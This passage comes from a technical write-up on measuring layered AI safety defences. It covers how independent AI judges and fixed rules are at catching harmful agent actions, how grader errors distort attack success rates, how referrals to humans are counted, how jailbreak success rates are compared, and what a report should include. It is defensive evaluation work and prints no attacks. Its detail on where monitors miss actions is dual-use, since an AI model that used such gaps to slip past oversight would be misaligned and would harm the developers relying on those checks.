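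Yang's range for the odds ratio between two layers' misses was 0.5 to 2. For the fixed rules paired with each of four AI judges, the 90% intervals were 0.31 to 10.02, 0.56 to 2.32, 0.37 to 1.79 and 0.36 to 1.35. All four include 1, but none lies entirely within the range. Three were too wide to fit within it even if the estimated odds ratio had been exactly 1.

When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, one interval narrowed to between 0.51 and 1.59, which is within the range. Correcting for testing four pairs raised the p-value from 0.046 to 0.184.

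Yang had set a second criterion, a correlation below 0.30. All four pairs met it, but so did two judges whose misses had an odds ratio of 8.5. One of those judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions and the other missed 17%. With such different miss rates, their correlation could not have exceeded about 0.27 even if the second judge had missed everything the first did. Yang had included pairs of judges to check the criterion and rejected it for this reason.

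Establishing independence can take more data than detecting a departure from it. If the two layers in the running example were exactly independent, the developer would need about 1,250 separate attacks per version for an 80% chance of showing that the Bliss ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25. A safety case only has to show that the ratio is below 1.25, which would take about 900 attacks per version.

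### Errors in grading

These calculations assume that the grader labels every response correctly. Alotaibi and Ahmed used an AI grader at the setting that should make its answers least random. They sent it the same input twice in 6,474 cases, and in 4.7% of them the two verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed. To reduce this noise, they graded each distinct response five times, took the majority verdict and gave identical responses the same label.

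The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second AI grader judged 167 of these to be successful attacks. Treating all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences, but not at all for the guard model, which had blocked nearly everything before grading.

One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. By the researcher's labels, the grader missed 31% of the successful attacks, and 15% of the responses it labelled as successes were failures. These figures probably overstate the errors in the full data, because most of the sampled responses were difficult for the grader.

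Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of such errors. If α is the true attack success rate, then on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of successful attacks that the grader labels correctly and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

Missed successes and false successes affect the reference models differently. Suppose the grader misses 10% of successes in every version but never mislabels a failure. In the running example, the interaction contrast falls from 0.15 to 0.135, but the Bliss ratio stays at 0.75 because the factor of 0.9 cancels. If the grader instead catches every success but labels 10% of failures as successes, the Bliss ratio rises to 0.91 and most of the measured synergy disappears.

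A much smaller grading error can mislead when the layers are strong. Suppose the two layers that each reduce attack success to 4% are exactly independent, so the pair lets through 0.2% of attacks. A grader that mislabels 1% of failures as successes would give a rate of about 1.2% for the pair. This is nearly four times the Bliss prediction from the other measured rates, so the layers would look strongly antagonistic.

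Grading errors can also differ between versions of a system. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader raises more false alarms on one and misses more successes on the other. This could easily happen in an ablation study, since refusal training can change how a model writes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. For a safety stack, human raters could label a random sample of responses from every configuration.

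### Referrals to a human

Even with perfect grading, a study needs a rule for counting outcomes that are neither a success nor a failure. In Yang's study, the GPT-5.5 judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human, and the other layers each referred between 2 and 17. Yang reports that five conclusions reversed depending on how referrals were counted.

| Result | Referrals count as catches | Referrals count as misses |
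|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of the GPT-5.5 judge | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons on one data set in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra actions caught by adding the GPT-5.5 judge to the other three | 21 | 13 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

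All of these changes favour the GPT-5.5 judge when referrals count as catches, though several are differences of degree rather than reversals. Counting referrals as catches is appropriate only if a person actually reviews the actions. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so reports the results both ways.

### Comparing results from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities. In one of their examples, a study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study could choose from 392 responses per goal for its own attack, but had only one for the rival. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

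Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated plain harmful prompts 50 times each on a Llama 2 model, at a setting that makes its answers highly variable. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Another study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, although it used a different grader.

Some test prompts aren't harmful. One published set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. In an ablation study, harmless prompts answered in every configuration would raise the Bliss ratio, just as a grader's false alarms do.

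The model that answers may also differ from the one the researcher requested. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 but received answers from Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the version name recorded with each call. Test conditions matter even when the recorded version is the same. One version of Claude Sonnet raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions in one round of data collection and on 6 in another.

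### What to report

Medical researchers often leave out information that readers need to judge an interaction. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a review of 52 articles on clinical trials, found that many gave results only on a relative scale. In *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, 84 of 149 reports claimed that an interaction analysis was planned in advance, but only three stated the expected direction of the interaction.

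A report on a safety stack should include:

- **Every configuration:** the attack success rate with its confidence interval, the number of attacks, and whether all configurations faced the same ones.
- **The attacker:** the method, what the attacker knew about the defences, the number of attempts allowed, and whether the rate counts single attempts or goals.
- **False refusals:** the rate for every configuration, and the set of harmless requests behind it. One probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed had set to block 1% of one collection of harmless instructions blocked 26% of another.
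- **The system:** the order of the layers, their thresholds, what happens when a layer is off, and the model version recorded on every call.
- **Grading:** the definition of a successful attack, the grader's error rates for each configuration, and the treatment of abstentions and referrals.
- **The reference model:** the developer's choice before the test, with the expected direction of any interaction. A claim of independence also needs the largest departure that the developer is willing to ignore.
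- **At least two scales:** for example, the interaction contrast and the Bliss ratio, both with intervals. Knol and VanderWeele's 2012 recommendations for epidemiologists similarly call for additive and multiplicative measures. With 300 shared attacks, the running example would give a contrast of 0.15 (0.11 to 0.19) and a ratio of 0.75 (0.63 to 0.89). The report should also explain what the signs mean. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* proposes reversing the sign of RERI for protective factors, so that a positive value means they do better together than the additive scale predicts. The running example would score −0.19.
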